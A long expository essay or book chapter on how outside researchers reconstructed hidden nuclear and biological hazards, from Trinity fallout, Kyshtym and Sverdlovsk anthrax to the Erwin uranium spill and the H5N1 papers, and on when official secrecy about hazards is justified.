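Philippe, Alzner and colleagues (2023) used this record to follow the clouds from Trinity and 93 Nevada tests in *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests*. They simulated each cloud starting ten minutes after the explosion, using the height given in government reports. They filled it with nine million simulated particles of different sizes and let the recorded winds carry them for ten days. Heavy particles fell sooner, and rain brought others down. The researchers then calculated how much radioactivity each particle still had when it landed.

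They found that Trinity's fallout had reached 46 states within ten days. To test this result, they repeated the calculation with ten slightly different versions of the 1945 weather, of which six gave 46 states and four gave 45. Their map is also consistent with Webb's contaminated strawboard. In an earlier version of the results, reported by Blume, Trinity accounted for 87 percent of all the fallout deposited in New Mexico. These figures describe what landed on the ground, and faint traces in a distant state do not mean anyone there received a harmful dose.

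For 51 Nevada tests, the researchers compared their results with the National Cancer Institute's county estimates of iodine-131. For bombs exploded on towers, 59 percent of the values agreed within a factor of two, and 97 percent within a factor of ten, so the map is more reliable for broad patterns than for a single county. For bombs exploded high in the air, the standard particle sizes typically gave about a fortieth of the institute's figure, and the researchers widened the range of sizes until the two agreed. Because they adjusted the model to match, that agreement is not independent evidence that it works. Trinity, however, was a tower test, and tower tests had not needed this adjustment.

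Ketterer (2023) provided a separate check by measuring plutonium in soil along five New Mexico highway routes. Trinity's plutonium has a different mix of isotopes from that of later fallout, and at several places near the site it made up more than half of the plutonium in the soil.

Philippe and colleagues could not have made their map without official data. Governments supplied the time, place and power of each explosion and the height of its cloud, and the institute's estimates rest largely on sticky sheets of film that the Commission had set out to catch fallout. The government still has not said which bombs used plutonium and which used uranium. The researchers assumed that all of them used plutonium and calculated that this changed the main results by less than about 10 percent, so keeping the material secret did little to prevent outsiders from estimating the hazard.

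In July 2025 Congress extended compensation to people in New Mexico who had lived downwind of Trinity and later developed certain cancers. Local campaigners had sought this for years, so the study was at most one reason for the change. In July 2026 Philippe's group released its maps and county figures in a public archive, *Data from* (2026), which lets other researchers check the results.

### What French files added in Polynesia

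Sébastien Philippe had already examined French tests in the South Pacific. He and the journalist Tomas Statius published their findings in the book *Toxique* in 2021, and Philippe published a technical paper with two other colleagues in 2022. He and his colleagues used a similar weather model, but they also had military records that France had declassified in 2013, including measurements of radioactivity in air, water and food. They concluded that some of the 2006 dose estimates from France's atomic energy agency, the CEA, were two to ten times too low, partly because the agency had not properly counted contaminated rainwater that islanders drank.

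Their most disputed result concerned Centaure, a 1974 test whose cloud reached Tahiti. They calculated that about 110,000 people might have received at least one millisievert (0.1 rem), a small dose but the threshold for compensation under French law.

Outside scientists could trace the cloud's path from weather data, but they needed the files to learn what officers had known. According to the French Senate report *Reconnaître les victimes de l’exposition aux essais nucléaires français* (Buffet, 2026), officers knew the cloud's dangerous path 48 hours before it reached Tahiti but did not tell people to take shelter.

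The CEA spent 90,000 euros on a campaign to counter the findings, including a booklet for Polynesians, according to Islands Business' *France spent €90,000 countering research into impact of Pacific nuclear tests*. The CEA defended the booklet as factual and scientifically rigorous, and a former head of its weapons division denied that it was a response to *Toxique*. But France's nuclear safety authority later acknowledged uncertainties in the CEA's calculations and told a parliamentary inquiry that nobody could prove that people had received less than the threshold dose.

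The inquiry published its report in June 2025. Its members condemned decades of official secrecy about contamination and called for a new compensation system, according to *Toxic* by Disclose, the news organization that had worked on the 2021 investigation. A higher dose estimate does not by itself show how many people became ill. Buffet also cites a 2023 study of 395 thyroid cancer patients and 555 other people that found no clear link between the disease and the tests. The study estimated that the tests might account for 0.6 to 7.7 percent of thyroid cancers among people who lived there at the time.

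Because neither side could establish individual doses precisely, French legislators proposed to stop requiring a minimum dose for compensation. A bill that the lower house passed unanimously in January 2026 would compensate people who had been in specified places at specified times and developed a listed disease. The Senate amended the bill and returned it to the lower house on May 28 (Assemblée nationale, text of the bill, 2026).

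## How did outsiders uncover secret Soviet accidents?

Unlike the US government, which announced its Nevada nuclear tests, the Soviet government announced nothing when a waste tank exploded at Mayak in 1957, so outsiders first had to establish that there had been an accident.

The exiled biologist Medvedev (1976) brought a nuclear waste accident in the Urals to public attention almost in passing. His article in the British magazine *New Scientist*, *Two decades of dissidence*, was about why Soviet scientists had turned against their government, and he gave the accident as one reason. He wrote, without citing a source, that nuclear waste in shallow burial grounds had overheated in 1958 and erupted "like a violent volcano", that winds had carried the dust hundreds of miles, and that hundreds of people had died.

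When a reporter asked Sir John Hill, chairman of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, about the story a few days later, he called it "a figment of the imagination". Medvedev was dumbfounded because he had assumed that Western experts knew about the accident, according to *Nuclear Disaster in the Urals* (Patterson, 1979), a review of his later book of the same title. He set out to prove from published research that the accident had happened.

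### Clues in the ecology journals

Medvedev already knew of a secret station that studied the effects of radioactivity in the region, because an old professor had invited him to work there in 1958. He refused because censors would have controlled what he published, but he knew some of the people who accepted. Their names disappeared from scientific journals and returned in the late 1960s, after censorship had eased, on papers about radioactive lakes, soils, plants and animals. The scientists called the contamination "experimental" and did not say where it was.

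Medvedev collected more than a hundred such papers and considered whether anyone could have carried out these experiments on purpose. Stanley Auerbach, an ecologist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later repeated the search with colleagues and went through the clues at a public meeting in May 1979. The meeting is transcribed in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Another Perspective of the 1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1979).

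One clue that there had been an accident was the size of the contaminated area. The papers described three contaminated lakes of about 4.5 to 20 square kilometers, and no ecologist would deliberately contaminate a lake that large for an experiment. In one study, researchers had collected 21 contaminated deer. Deer range widely, and the 21 were presumably only part of a herd, so the contaminated land had to be extensive too.

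Another clue was the amount of strontium-90, up to 3.4 millicuries per square meter. Auerbach, who had done such field work, said this was too much for a planned experiment and close to the level at which radiation harms living things. Patterson points to a study in which radiation had killed whole stands of mature trees, with the worst damage on the windward side, as one would expect if the wind had carried the material in.

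The censors had removed place names, but the authors still had to name the species and soils they had studied. Auerbach's group compared these with Russian reference works and found that they all occurred together in only one region, in the southern Urals. The censors had also left in one mention of Chelyabinsk Province.

Lev Tumerman, a Soviet scientist who had emigrated to Israel, gave an eyewitness account of driving through the area around 1960. Time's *A Mysterious Wasteland* quotes his description of a road sign that told motorists not to stop for the next 20 miles, and of a landscape with "only chimneys of destroyed homes".

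Western experts could have noticed some of this earlier. Soviet scientists presented one of the studies at a 1971 conference in Geneva, and nobody in the audience asked a question. Medvedev pointed out that Sir John Hill had chaired the session.

### Why nuclear officials did not believe it

Other nuclear experts shared Hill's skepticism. Harold Agnew, the director of Los Alamos, and Edward Teller challenged Medvedev to produce "concrete evidence". Understanding Society notes that William Stratton and colleagues rejected Medvedev's reasoning in *Science* in 1979, calling a steam explosion in a waste tank "most improbable". Scientists at Los Alamos at first attributed the contamination to fallout from bomb tests at Novaya Zemlya, more than a thousand miles to the north.

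Officials at the US Department of Energy reasoned from their own experience. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* reproduces a January 1978 letter in which the department's under secretary told a congressman that its safety analysts had been "unable to conceive of a credible accident" in which radioactive waste exploded. He admitted that the department had no concrete information about how the Soviets had handled their waste in the 1950s. What his analysts knew about American tanks therefore gave them little basis for ruling out an explosion in a Soviet one.

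Two details in Medvedev's account also made it easy to doubt. He had blamed "nuclear reactions" in the waste, which physicists had good reason to find implausible, and he had placed the accident near the town of Blagoveshchensk, on the wrong side of the Urals. In December 1976 a CIA analyst reported finding no nuclear waste burial site there.

Some of the skeptics had a stake in the answer, since Americans were then arguing about where to put their own nuclear waste. This may help explain why so many of them dismissed the whole event when they had reason to doubt only the explanation given for it, though it does not make their technical objections wrong.

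### Two laboratories, one wasteland

Auerbach's group accepted that the zone existed but corrected Medvedev's account of it. By Auerbach's estimate, that account implied that a single lake held a billion curies of strontium-90, more than all the strontium in Hanford's waste tanks. Medvedev had assumed that the lake had no outlet and that all the strontium on the surrounding land had washed into it. Auerbach thought the lake held at most a thousandth of that amount.

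The group then used the mix of radioactive substances to work out what kind of material had escaped. When uranium splits, it produces strontium-90 and cesium-137 with about equal radioactivity, and the two decay at nearly the same rate. The Soviet papers reported more than a hundred times as much strontium as cesium. Fallout from a bomb or a burning reactor would not have this ratio, so someone had probably removed the cesium from the material before it escaped.

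Cerium-144 was also abundant at the start of one study of the lakes. Its half-life is about 285 days, so only about one part in 7,000 remains after ten years (2^(−3,650/285)). The waste had therefore been a year or two old when it escaped, and could not have lain in the ground for many years, contrary to what Medvedev had thought.

At the meeting, a commissioner asked Auerbach whether he had seen secret intelligence about the accident. Auerbach said this was a "very difficult kind of question" for him to address, but that no such intelligence had changed his presentation. His listeners could not tell whether he had known the answer in advance, although they could check his argument against the Soviet journals.

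*Analysis of the 1957-1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach, 1980) presented the group's conclusions in *Science*. They estimated that the zone contained 100,000 to 1,000,000 curies of strontium-90. In a passage quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *USSR nuclear accident 'confirmed'*, they said the most likely cause was a chemical explosion of waste from a military plutonium plant. They thought at least 25 to 100 square kilometers were highly contaminated, and that fainter traces might cover more than 1,000.

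Two Los Alamos researchers, Soran and Stillman (1982), accepted in *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster* that there was a contaminated area, but they blamed years of carelessness rather than a waste accident. Hanford's reactors had discharged their cooling water into the Columbia River. Soran and Stillman argued that if Mayak had done the same with the Techa, which carries about a thousandth as much water, the contamination would have been far worse. Acid fumes from the plant's smokestack could have killed the vegetation. Officials might then have moved the villagers and burned their houses, which would explain Tumerman's chimneys "without even opening the possibility of a nuclear disaster".

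They were less certain than this suggests. They thought Mayak might have dumped liquid waste in a dry lake bed, and that strong winds could have spread the dust once the waste dried. They even allowed that ammonium nitrate and solvent in the dried mud might have exploded, which most people would call a waste accident. Much of their evidence came from unnamed informants, so outside readers could not check it as they could the ecology papers.

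### What the Soviet government admitted

In June 1989, the Soviet Union admitted the 1957 explosion in a brief item by the news agency Tass about a local debate over a new nuclear power plant, according to Deseret News' *USSR admits '57 N-blast at weapons plant*. A deputy minister had told reporters of a chemical explosion in a waste tank. The Los Angeles Times reported that the radioactive trail was 105 kilometers long and 8 or 9 kilometers wide, covering roughly 900 square kilometers.

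Medvedev was right that there had been a major waste explosion, and the ecology papers led him to the right province after a wrong first guess. He was wrong about the nuclear reactions. Nobody has confirmed his claim that hundreds of people died, and he could not have got that figure from papers about fish and deer. Tass said there were no casualties.

Trabalka and colleagues were most accurate about the cause. A report that the Soviet Union sent to the International Atomic Energy Agency in July 1989 confirmed that cerium had dominated the mixture, which contained almost no cesium. Strontium-90 and its decay product made up 5.4 percent of the radioactivity, and about half of that was the strontium itself. About 54,000 of the 2 million curies that left the site were therefore strontium-90 (2,000,000 × 0.054/2), roughly half the low end of the Oak Ridge range. That is a good result for people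 who could not visit the area. They dated the accident to the winter of 1957–58, which was a few months late.

Soran and Stillman were wrong about the explosion but right about the river, which Medvedev's first article had not mentioned. Their idea about the wind also had some basis, since in the spring of 1967 wind blew radioactive dust from the dried shore of Lake Karachay, where Mayak dumped liquid waste. The district had several sources of contamination, and a contaminated lake does not show which reached it first.

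The official account was also flawed. Tass said that more than 10,000 people had been "urgently evacuated", although most of them had waited at least eight months. The admission came so late that more than half of the strontium had already decayed.

### What the CIA knew, and why it said little

The CIA heard about an accident within months. In May 1958 it reported that Soviet visitors to the Brussels world's fair were talking about an accidental atomic explosion in Chelyabinsk Province. According to a March 1959 report, shops in the city of Kamensk-Uralsky closed as a precaution, and new food arrived by train and truck two days later. The report also described a few leading citizens who angered the rest by wearing small radiation counters. By early 1961 another source had described pollution in the Techa River and an explosion at Kyshtym, but could not say whether the explosion was nuclear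 or chemical.

The public saw these reports only in November 1977, after the antinuclear group Critical Mass requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. The CIA released 14 items, most with deletions, and withheld 15 more. Critical Mass accused the agency of keeping silent for nearly twenty years. A CIA spokesman replied that the documents would "have to stand on their own two feet", according to NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*.

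Rabl argues that the CIA had a clear picture of the Kyshtym accident by 1960, from informants and spy photographs, and kept it from the public to protect the young nuclear industry and avoid questions about Hanford. An internal CIA memo, *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), supports part of this. Advisers had suggested publishing an unclassified account to correct exaggerated stories, but the memo recommended against it, partly because the CIA might "get caught in the middle" of the "intense debate" in the United States over nuclear power and waste.

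But the same official called an explosion in a waste store "a scientifically incredible event" and referred to a reactor accident. If that was the agency's view in 1978, it did not clearly understand the cause in 1960. The released reports also give different dates and numbers of deaths. The CIA's formal grounds for withholding material were national security and the protection of its sources and methods. Protecting sources is a real concern when an informant may still have family in the Soviet Union. The memo shows that domestic politics mattered in 1978, but it is weak evidence about why officials kept quiet in 1958, when there was still little public debate to avoid.

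The secrecy kept useful information from ecologists. The CIA reports named the river and the nearby towns, and Auerbach's group used these details once the reports were public. With even a summary in 1960, ecologists would have known where to look.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began to die of anthrax, a bacterial disease that usually affects livestock. At least 66 died. When the outbreak became known abroad, Soviet officials said the victims had eaten or handled tainted meat. American intelligence officials suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory in the city, which would have been evidence of a breach of the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons.

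The Soviet explanation was believable because anthrax was common among animals in the region and people can catch it from meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned for the treaty, questioned Soviet health officials in Moscow in 1986, helped bring some of them to the United States in 1988 to present their case, and judged their account plausible. He also kept asking to visit the city. His mistake shows the danger of judging a case mainly on evidence that the accused has selected, as the IAEA's advisers also did after Chernobyl.

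Two Sverdlovsk pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had better evidence because they had hidden autopsy notes and tissue samples from the KGB, the Soviet security service, which had confiscated the hospital records. *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak of 1979* (Abramova, Grinberg and colleagues, 1993) reported that damage in the victims' chests showed they had inhaled the spores.

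President Boris Yeltsin, who had led the Communist Party in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, admitted in May 1992 that the military was responsible. Meselson and a team of American and Russian researchers arrived the next month. They had an official list of the dead, and the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin interviewed families to find out where each person had lived and worked. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) reported the results in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979*.

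When investigators marked the victims' daytime locations on a map, most fell in a narrow strip that ran from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Some victims lived elsewhere but had attended army reserve classes inside the strip that week. Farther out along the same line, sheep and cows had died in villages up to 50 kilometers away. Weather records from the city airport showed that the wind had blown in this direction on Monday, April 2, two days before the first victims fell ill.

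Tainted meat would not produce this pattern, because shoppers carry meat home in every direction. The map established the source of the outbreak much more firmly than a politician's admission could, but it could not show what had gone wrong inside the laboratory. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons program, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that workers had failed to replace a filter, though he had learned this secondhand.

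Meselson's team estimated that less than a gram of spores might have been enough to cause the outbreak. Some victims fell ill as late as six weeks after the release, so a prompt and honest warning could have saved lives. Doctors could have given antibiotics first to everyone who had been downwind that Monday. Officials did hand out antibiotics and vaccinate people, but they told residents to beware of uninspected meat.

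### The price of writing it down

Medvedev could publish his findings because he was already in exile. The Soviet authorities had confined him to a psychiatric hospital over a book about Trofim Lysenko, the pseudoscientist Stalin had favored, and later took away his citizenship. The ecologists whose papers he used had stayed in the country and kept up the pretense that they were studying an experiment.

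Alexander Nikitin, a former submarine officer, had inspected nuclear safety for the Defense Ministry. In the mid-1990s he helped the Norwegian environmental group Bellona write *The Russian Northern Fleet*, a report on the navy's aging nuclear submarines, its stores of spent reactor fuel and its past reactor accidents. In February 1996, before the report came out, Russia's Federal Security Service arrested him in St. Petersburg. Prosecutors charged him with treason and revealing state secrets, and he faced up to twenty years in prison.

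Nikitin said that everything he had contributed came from open sources, and Bellona compiled earlier publications to show it. Prosecutors maintained that some of it came from secret papers he had read at a naval academy. Military experts testified for the prosecution about which passages were secret, relying on Defense Ministry decrees. The decrees were themselves secret, and some were issued after he had done the work, so he could not have looked up the rules he was accused of breaking. Russian law also prohibited officials from classifying information about accidents and environmental hazards that endangered the public.

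He spent ten months in jail, and the authorities then restricted his movements for years. A St. Petersburg court acquitted him in December 1999, and the Supreme Court rejected the prosecutors' last appeal in September 2000. Grigory Pasko, a naval journalist, had reported on the dumping of radioactive waste in the Sea of Japan. A military court convicted him of treason in 2001 and sentenced him to four years.

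## When is there a real security reason to hide hazard information?

Russian courts eventually rejected the case against Alexander Nikitin, but governments sometimes have good reason to fear that describing a hazard will help someone build a weapon. The best example is the hydrogen bomb the United States tested at Bikini in March 1954, because the ash that fell on the crew of the Lucky Dragon also held evidence of how the bomb worked.

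### What the ash gave away

On the day he examined the boat, Yasushi Nishiwaki wrote to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission to ask which radioactive substances the explosion had produced, so that doctors could treat the men. He never got a reply, according to Tokyo Tech Museum and Archives' *Scientist Yasushi Nishiwaki in the Nuclear Age*. The chairman may have been embarrassed, but a full list of the substances and their amounts would also have partly described the bomb.

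American experts knew this because they had studied Soviet bombs in the same way. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) recounts that a panel under the engineer Vannevar Bush reviewed debris from the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 and learned a good deal about the type of bomb and how the Soviets had made it. Bush later urged the US government to postpone its first hydrogen bomb test, in 1952, and testified that the test had surely helped the Soviet program. The physicist Hans Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that the United States had given British scientists debris from a 1955 Soviet test, and that they got the key idea for their own hydrogen bomb from it. He thought the Soviets had probably learned from American debris too, but said he couldn't prove it.

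Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who had left Los Alamos in 1944 and now worked at a London hospital, made a similar inference without any government's help. According to public accounts, a hydrogen bomb used a small fission explosion, which splits heavy nuclei, to set off a much larger fusion explosion, which joins light ones. Fission leaves a lot of radioactive debris and fusion much less, so the new bomb should have been far more powerful than the old ones without producing much more debris. Rotblat repeated this account on the BBC in April 1954. That summer he met Nishiwaki at a conference in Belgium and received Nishiwaki's estimates of the radioactivity that had fallen on the boat.

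The figures were much too high for the bomb Rotblat had described on television. He concluded that the bomb had a third stage, in which the fusion explosion caused much more fission. Time's *The U-Bomb* pointed to another public hint, the Commission's own description of the residue as "fission products".

According to Pugwash (2014), the scientists' organization that Rotblat helped to found, the head of Britain's atomic energy authority persuaded him not to publish. His reason was that the Americans were still angry about Klaus Fuchs and might think Rotblat was using secrets from Los Alamos. In February 1955, the Commission issued a report on fallout that Rotblat considered misleading, and he decided to publish after all. His article appeared that spring and caused an uproar.

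In *Regarding the Nature of the Fallout Path of the Hydrogen Bomb*, a report from the archive of a Soviet weapons institute, Emanuel (1955) combined Rotblat's article with press stories about the Lucky Dragon and the Commission's table of radiation doses at different distances from Bikini. He compared this information with fallout from Soviet tests and concluded that the American bomb had contained a large quantity of fissionable material. His colleagues had developed the method partly to protect people and animals near their own test site.

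This is one of the strongest cases for secrecy in the fallout record. The Commission published the doses to explain a danger to the public, and within six months Soviet scientists were using them to study the weapon. The practical gain was probably small, though. Emanuel needed secret Soviet data to interpret the American figures, and the Soviet Union exploded a hydrogen bomb only three months later, so its scientists must already have done most of the design work.

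Refusing to answer Nishiwaki achieved even less. A laboratory at the University of Tokyo identified close to 30 radioactive substances in the ash within a month, and any government that could collect some fallout could have done the same. The crew's doctors had to start treatment without knowing which substances the ash contained. The Commission could at least have told them to watch for iodine and strontium, which every fission explosion produces, without giving amounts.

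Officials have been more successful at protecting finer details. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* includes a documentary on the test. Censors cut parts of it, apparently to protect the weapon's design, but viewers can still learn what happened to the islanders.

### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) calls this kind of danger an information hazard, which he defines as a risk that arises when true information spreads and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The term is easy to confuse with hazard information, which helps people avoid harm. The Commission's dose table was both, since it could help a family decide whether to take shelter, but it could also help Emanuel study the bomb.

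Bostrom distinguishes several types of information hazard. A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as a weapon blueprint or the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws attention to facts that are already available. Rotblat's article spread an idea without giving a blueprint. A British physicist later wrote that it had made clear both how cheap and simple such bombs could be and how much radioactivity they could release. A government might well want to hide the bombs' low cost and simplicity, but the public had a strong claim to know about the radioactivity, and Rotblat could hardly explain one without the other.

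Calling a fact an information hazard means only that harm might follow if it spreads. Deciding whether to hide it also requires comparing that harm with the harm of leaving people ignorant.

### Where the Smyth Report drew the line

The Manhattan Project had to choose what to withhold in 1945, when it published its own history days after the bombing of Nagasaki. The Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth wrote the history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, for scientists and engineers who could explain the bomb to their fellow citizens. He acknowledged that secrecy had affected both its content and its emphasis.

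General Groves had a different reason for publishing the Smyth Report. Wellerstein explains in *The Smyth Report* (2017) that about half a million people had worked on the Manhattan Project, and Groves feared that they would leak its secrets bit by bit unless he told them where the limits were. They could talk about anything in the report, but could go to prison for revealing more. According to Wellerstein's *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012), Groves also wanted Smyth to name more people, because scientists who felt slighted might give away secrets while claiming credit.

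Quist reproduces the rules that Smyth drew up with Richard Tolman, Groves's adviser. To be included, a fact had to help readers understand the project or be useful to American scientists. It also had to be harmless, for example because competent scientists already knew it or could deduce it, because it had no real bearing on making bombs, or because 15 scientists working together in a good college laboratory could discover it within a year. Smyth kept most of the basic physics and cut the bomb design work, the metallurgy and much of the chemistry.

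Critics thought Groves had this backward. They argued that an outline of which methods had worked might save a rival years, and that anyone who followed it would discover the details along the way. The Soviets translated the report very carefully. American officials had removed from the second edition a sentence about an unexpected problem that nearly stopped the Hanford reactors. In 1948 the physicist Arnold Kramish found the sentence in the Russian translation, whose editors had evidently compared the two editions. Removing it may only have drawn their attention to it.

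The rules contained little about safety. After the war, a committee led by Tolman listed eight reasons to release a secret, such as advancing science or the fact that outsiders already knew it. None was that somebody needed the information to avoid getting hurt. The committee's three reasons for withholding information were protecting military security, patents, and the American position in international talks. An official following these lists could therefore justify withholding information to protect a patent more easily than releasing it to protect neighbors' health.

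The committee saw good reasons for close control of information if war was likely within five or ten years, but believed that the same secrecy would weaken the country "disastrously" in perhaps twenty years.

### Nine gallons in Erwin

On March 6, 2006, more than nine gallons of highly enriched uranium solution leaked from a pipe at Nuclear Fuel Services, a private company in Erwin, Tennessee, that makes fuel for the Navy's reactors. Nobody was hurt, according to World Nuclear News' *Military event revealed after over a year*. But the solution could have started a chain reaction if enough had collected in a nearby elevator pit. Facing South (2007) reports that it was "only a matter of luck" that the accident was not worse. Segrè had looked for the same danger at Oak Ridge, also in Tennessee, more than sixty years earlier.

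The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licensed the plant, had adopted a policy in 2004 of withholding its documents about the site from the public. Staff stamped them "Official Use Only", a marking below "Secret" that does not count as classification. They did the same for a naval fuel plant in Virginia. According to CBS News, they stamped more than 1,740 documents from the NRC's public archive, and even the papers that described the policy. The public first heard of the spill in spring 2007, from a brief passage in the NRC's annual report to Congress.

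The plant had real secrets. A thief who wanted uranium for a bomb could have used a floor plan, an inventory or a description of the guards' routine, and a foreign navy might have learned something from the composition of the fuel. But the thief would have gained very little from knowing that a pipe had leaked. FAS's *Uranium spill hidden from public because of NRC policy* notes that the marking also hid safety records that had nothing to do with the Navy. Gregory Jaczko, an NRC commissioner, pointed out in a memo that an informed person could work out the plant's name from other public documents despite the marking, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *Secrecy Shrouds Accident at Nuclear Plant*.

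The people of Erwin lost a legal right as well as information. After the spill, the NRC changed the plant's license and gave the public 20 days to request a hearing. Physics Today reported that the notice was in a document stamped "Official Use Only", so the public could not read it and nobody requested a hearing. Residents also could not see that the leak was part of a pattern. Grist's *Potentially deadly uranium spill in Tennessee kept secret* counted it as one of nine problems at the plant since 2005.

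In July 2007 the NRC (2007) released documents on the spill, including the order setting out what the company had to fix. The agency said the order "does not identify current security issues", and no theft or attack is known to have followed. By August the Sierra Club was planning to ask for a local hearing, according to an NRC list of press coverage. In this case officials could have blacked out the secrets in a few hours and released the hazard information.

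### The flu papers

Redaction was much less useful in the dispute over H5N1, a bird flu virus. The virus rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Madison, Wisconsin, reported that they had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

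In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that journals publish the main findings without the details needed to repeat the work. Its members feared that a state, a terrorist or a careless laboratory might make a virus that could start a pandemic. The argument for secrecy is stronger here than it was for the hydrogen bomb, because making a virus takes far less equipment than producing fissionable material, which requires a large plant, and a virus can spread by itself. A journal also cannot take back a method once it has published it.

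But public health laboratories wanted some of the same details so that they could check samples from birds and patients for the changes that let the virus spread. The board suggested giving the full papers only to people with a legitimate need, but officials found no practical way to choose the recipients in dozens of countries and stop them from passing the papers on. In the meantime, scientists who had not read the papers could not correct exaggerated reports about them. Many people believed that Fouchier's virus killed the ferrets that caught it through the air, but his revised paper made clear that it had not.

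Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favored full publication. In March the board approved Kawaoka's revised paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Michael Osterholm, who had voted against Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had given the board one-sided presentations. The journals published both papers in full that May and June.

Nobody has traced an outbreak or an attack to the published work. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because the critics feared a rare catastrophe. Even if publication had created a 1 percent chance of disaster every year, the chance of fourteen years without one would still be about 87 percent (0.99^14).

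The neighbors of the two laboratories needed facts such as how staff contained the virus and what the staff would do if someone caught it. Officials could have released those facts without revealing how to alter a flu virus.

### Accidents behind the laboratory door

In the United States, facts about incidents at laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens are often hard to get. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and politicians, and five people died. The next year Congress passed the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, which requires laboratories to report any theft, loss or release of the most dangerous pathogens. It also bars the agencies that receive these reports from disclosing them under the Freedom of Information Act.

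A thief could use a record showing which building held anthrax and how a lock had failed. But the FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from a scientist at an Army laboratory, who would not have needed public records to find the spores. Some laboratory managers give another reason for confidentiality, which is that staff will report their mistakes more readily if the reports are not made public.

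The rule can also hide accidents that laboratories fail to report. In February 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis after cleaning a chamber in which researchers exposed animals to the bacteria. She was ill for weeks before a doctor recognized the disease, and the university did not report the case to federal officials, though the law required it to. Officials learned of the case in April 2007, after the Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group, obtained the university's records under Texas law. The government then suspended the university's work on dangerous pathogens, and the university later paid a $1 million fine. A would-be thief learned little from the episode except that a cleaning procedure had been unsafe, and that information was useful to every other laboratory with a similar chamber.

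Federal officials have since shown that they can disclose more. In 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published a detailed account of how its own staff might have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax. The federal program that oversees these pathogens now also publishes yearly totals of reported releases, but it does not name the laboratories, so people who live near one cannot tell from the totals whether it had a release. None of these disclosures is known to have helped an attacker.

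### Do harmless pieces add up?

Officials who cannot show that any single fact is dangerous often rely instead on the *mosaic argument*, which holds that an adversary can combine many individually harmless facts into something harmful. Tolman's committee acted on this idea in 1945 when it advised against giving declassifiers its complete guide to what was secret, because the guide gave an overall picture of the project. The committee recommended giving each person only the part he needed.

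Emanuel's report shows that the argument can be right. Only Rotblat's article revealed the type of bomb to him on its own, and he used his other sources to check it. Some people in Washington had seen the risk. On February 2, 1955, about two weeks before the Commission released its fallout report, a reader of a draft by the Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, asked him whether the draft needed so many specific figures. The reader thought all of them had probably appeared before.

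The argument that harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined could justify withholding almost any fact. Outsiders also cannot easily dispute it, because only the officials know what the combined facts are supposed to reveal. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the US Supreme Court accepted this reasoning and gave the CIA wide freedom to decide what to withhold. The case concerned a Cold War program in which researchers had tested drugs on people, some without their knowledge. The Court let the agency withhold the names of universities and scientists who had taken part, so people who suspected they had been subjects lost a way to find out.

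Reviewers also need to combine separate pieces of information. Rotblat did this to warn the public, and Auerbach's group at Oak Ridge used studies of fish and soil to locate a Soviet accident. A rule that keeps every piece from a foreign analyst will usually keep it from reviewers too. The analyst may be less affected, because a government can buy instruments, recruit spies and run its own tests. An official who relies on the mosaic argument should therefore be able to explain, at least to a judge or a reviewer with a clearance, what conclusion the missing piece would support and why the adversary could not reach that conclusion without it.

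### A test for a withheld fact

A reader who learns that someone is withholding a fact about a hazard can ask four questions.

1. **Who could avoid harm by knowing it?** A laboratory that hears of another's unsafe cleaning procedure can change its own. If nobody could do anything differently, and no reviewer could use the fact to find a fault, there is less reason to release it.
2. **What could an adversary do with it that he cannot do now?** "It might help an enemy" is too vague. A good answer names a kind of adversary and the step that the fact would make easier, as the biosecurity board did for the flu papers.
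3. **Would a shorter version do?** The people of Erwin needed to know that uranium had leaked and what the company had to fix, but not where it stored the rest.
4. **Would officials still withhold it if it made them look good?** In August 1945 Groves tried to deny reports of radiation sickness in Japan because he feared that they would turn people against the bomb, according to Wellerstein. He would presumably have been happy to publish a report that the survivors were well, though it would have told an enemy just as much.

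## Can reviewers with security clearances replace outside review?

The public cannot judge whether a withheld fact is dangerous without seeing it, so someone else has to. One solution is to give a few outsiders security clearances, show them the secret work, and have them report their conclusions without revealing the secrets. The United States has used such reviewers in its nuclear program since 1947. Their usefulness has depended on who appointed them, what they were allowed to see, whether they could compel access, what they could publish, and whether anyone had to respond to their findings.

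### Teller's traffic cops

The Atomic Energy Commission both built reactors and judged their safety. In June 1947 it set up a panel of outside experts, the Reactor Safeguard Committee, to examine reactor hazards, according to NRC's *ACRS History*. Its chairman, Edward Teller, had earlier asked whether a bomb could ignite the air. NRC's *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom* quotes him recalling that the committee was "about as popular—and also necessary—as a traffic cop". The committee reviewed reactors that the Commission's laboratories and contractors wanted to build, and later one on a college campus in North Carolina.

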